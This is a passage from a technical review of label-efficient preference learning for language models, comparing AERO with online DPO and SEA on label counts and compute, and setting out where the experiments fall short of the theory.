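| Llama-3-8B | 38,400; 40.5% | 27,300; 44.4% | 18,300; 44.4% |

AERO uses 30–40% fewer labels than SEA with equal or better scores, and about half as many as online DPO. A control run on the 1-billion-parameter model used the same share of labels on randomly chosen prompts. AERO's average win rate was higher than the control's at every label count they shared, so part of the saving comes from choosing which prompts to label. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, style-corrected scores for the 8-billion-parameter model show no clear difference among AERO, online DPO and the untrained model.

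AERO's saving in labels required more computation. Over three runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, AERO requested 82,000 labels, compared with 192,000 for online DPO. But it generated 3.84 million responses, ten times as many as online DPO, and used about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67.

AERO's results differ from the theory of selective sampling in two ways. Under the gap assumption, APPO makes no mistakes when it doesn't request a label, but when Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 labels that AERO had supplied itself, only 76.4% agreed with the reward model acting as annotator. The theory also predicts that requests eventually stop, but with Llama-3.2-1B, AERO requested 11,200 labels between iterations 100 and 300 and 10,400 between 300 and 500. AERO sets its threshold by comparing the prompts in a batch with one another, so some always count as uncertain, however much the model has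 learned.

### How simulated labels affect the results

In every experiment here that trains a policy, the labeller scores each response separately, except where DeltaQwen assumes the answer. Preferences based on these scores cannot form cycles. Only Asghari and colleagues' labels follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction. In AERO's experiments, the response with the higher score always wins, whereas under Bradley–Terry the other response would sometimes win for any finite reward difference. Removing this noise makes small differences much easier to detect, as in the binary-search example, so the savings could be smaller with human labellers. Singhal and colleagues leave noisy and human feedback to future work.

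When the same reward model provides the labels and evaluates the results, the experiment fairly tests whether the learner finds responses that the model scores highly, but not whether users would prefer them. AlpacaEval reduces this problem by using a separate judge, though that judge is also a language model.

Each experiment tests only part of a theoretical claim:

| Experiment | Claim or assumption it tests | Important condition it does not test |
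|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | On-policy responses make better data without a bonus | Equal numbers of labels |
| Chen and colleagues | A bonus improves on passive exploration | A changing reward range |
| Asghari and colleagues | Uncertain pairs are more useful than random ones | Preferences outside the Bradley–Terry model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Good bandit choices also make good training data | On-policy responses |
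| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Linear features are adequate and answers help choose questions | Training a policy |
| Singhal and colleagues | Low disagreement makes a label unnecessary | Noisy labels and a known gap |

### Predictions that still lack a test

None of these experiments measures how the number of labels grows as the allowed shortfall ε shrinks. Win rates and benchmark scores leave out the KL term, and the best achievable J is unknown for a language model. The results therefore cannot show whether the number of labels grows as 1/ε² or as 1/ε, the rate that KL regularization makes possible.

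The experiments also do not test the dependence on coverage, β or the reward range. Researchers could test all three with a simulated labeller by making good responses rarer in the reference policy, repeating the run at several values of β, and multiplying the reward model's scores by a constant before drawing Bradley–Terry labels. They could then compare how many labels each method needs to reach the same fraction of the best observed improvement. This would show whether passive exploration deteriorates as quickly as the lower bounds allow and whether SE-POPO's advantage grows with the reward range.

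The assumption of a gap between the best and second-best response is harder to check, because a language model has too many possible responses to rank. An experiment could test it on a short list of candidates, using a fixed threshold instead of AERO's relative one. The number of requests should then level off if the gap exists, and continue to grow if new prompts keep producing near-ties.
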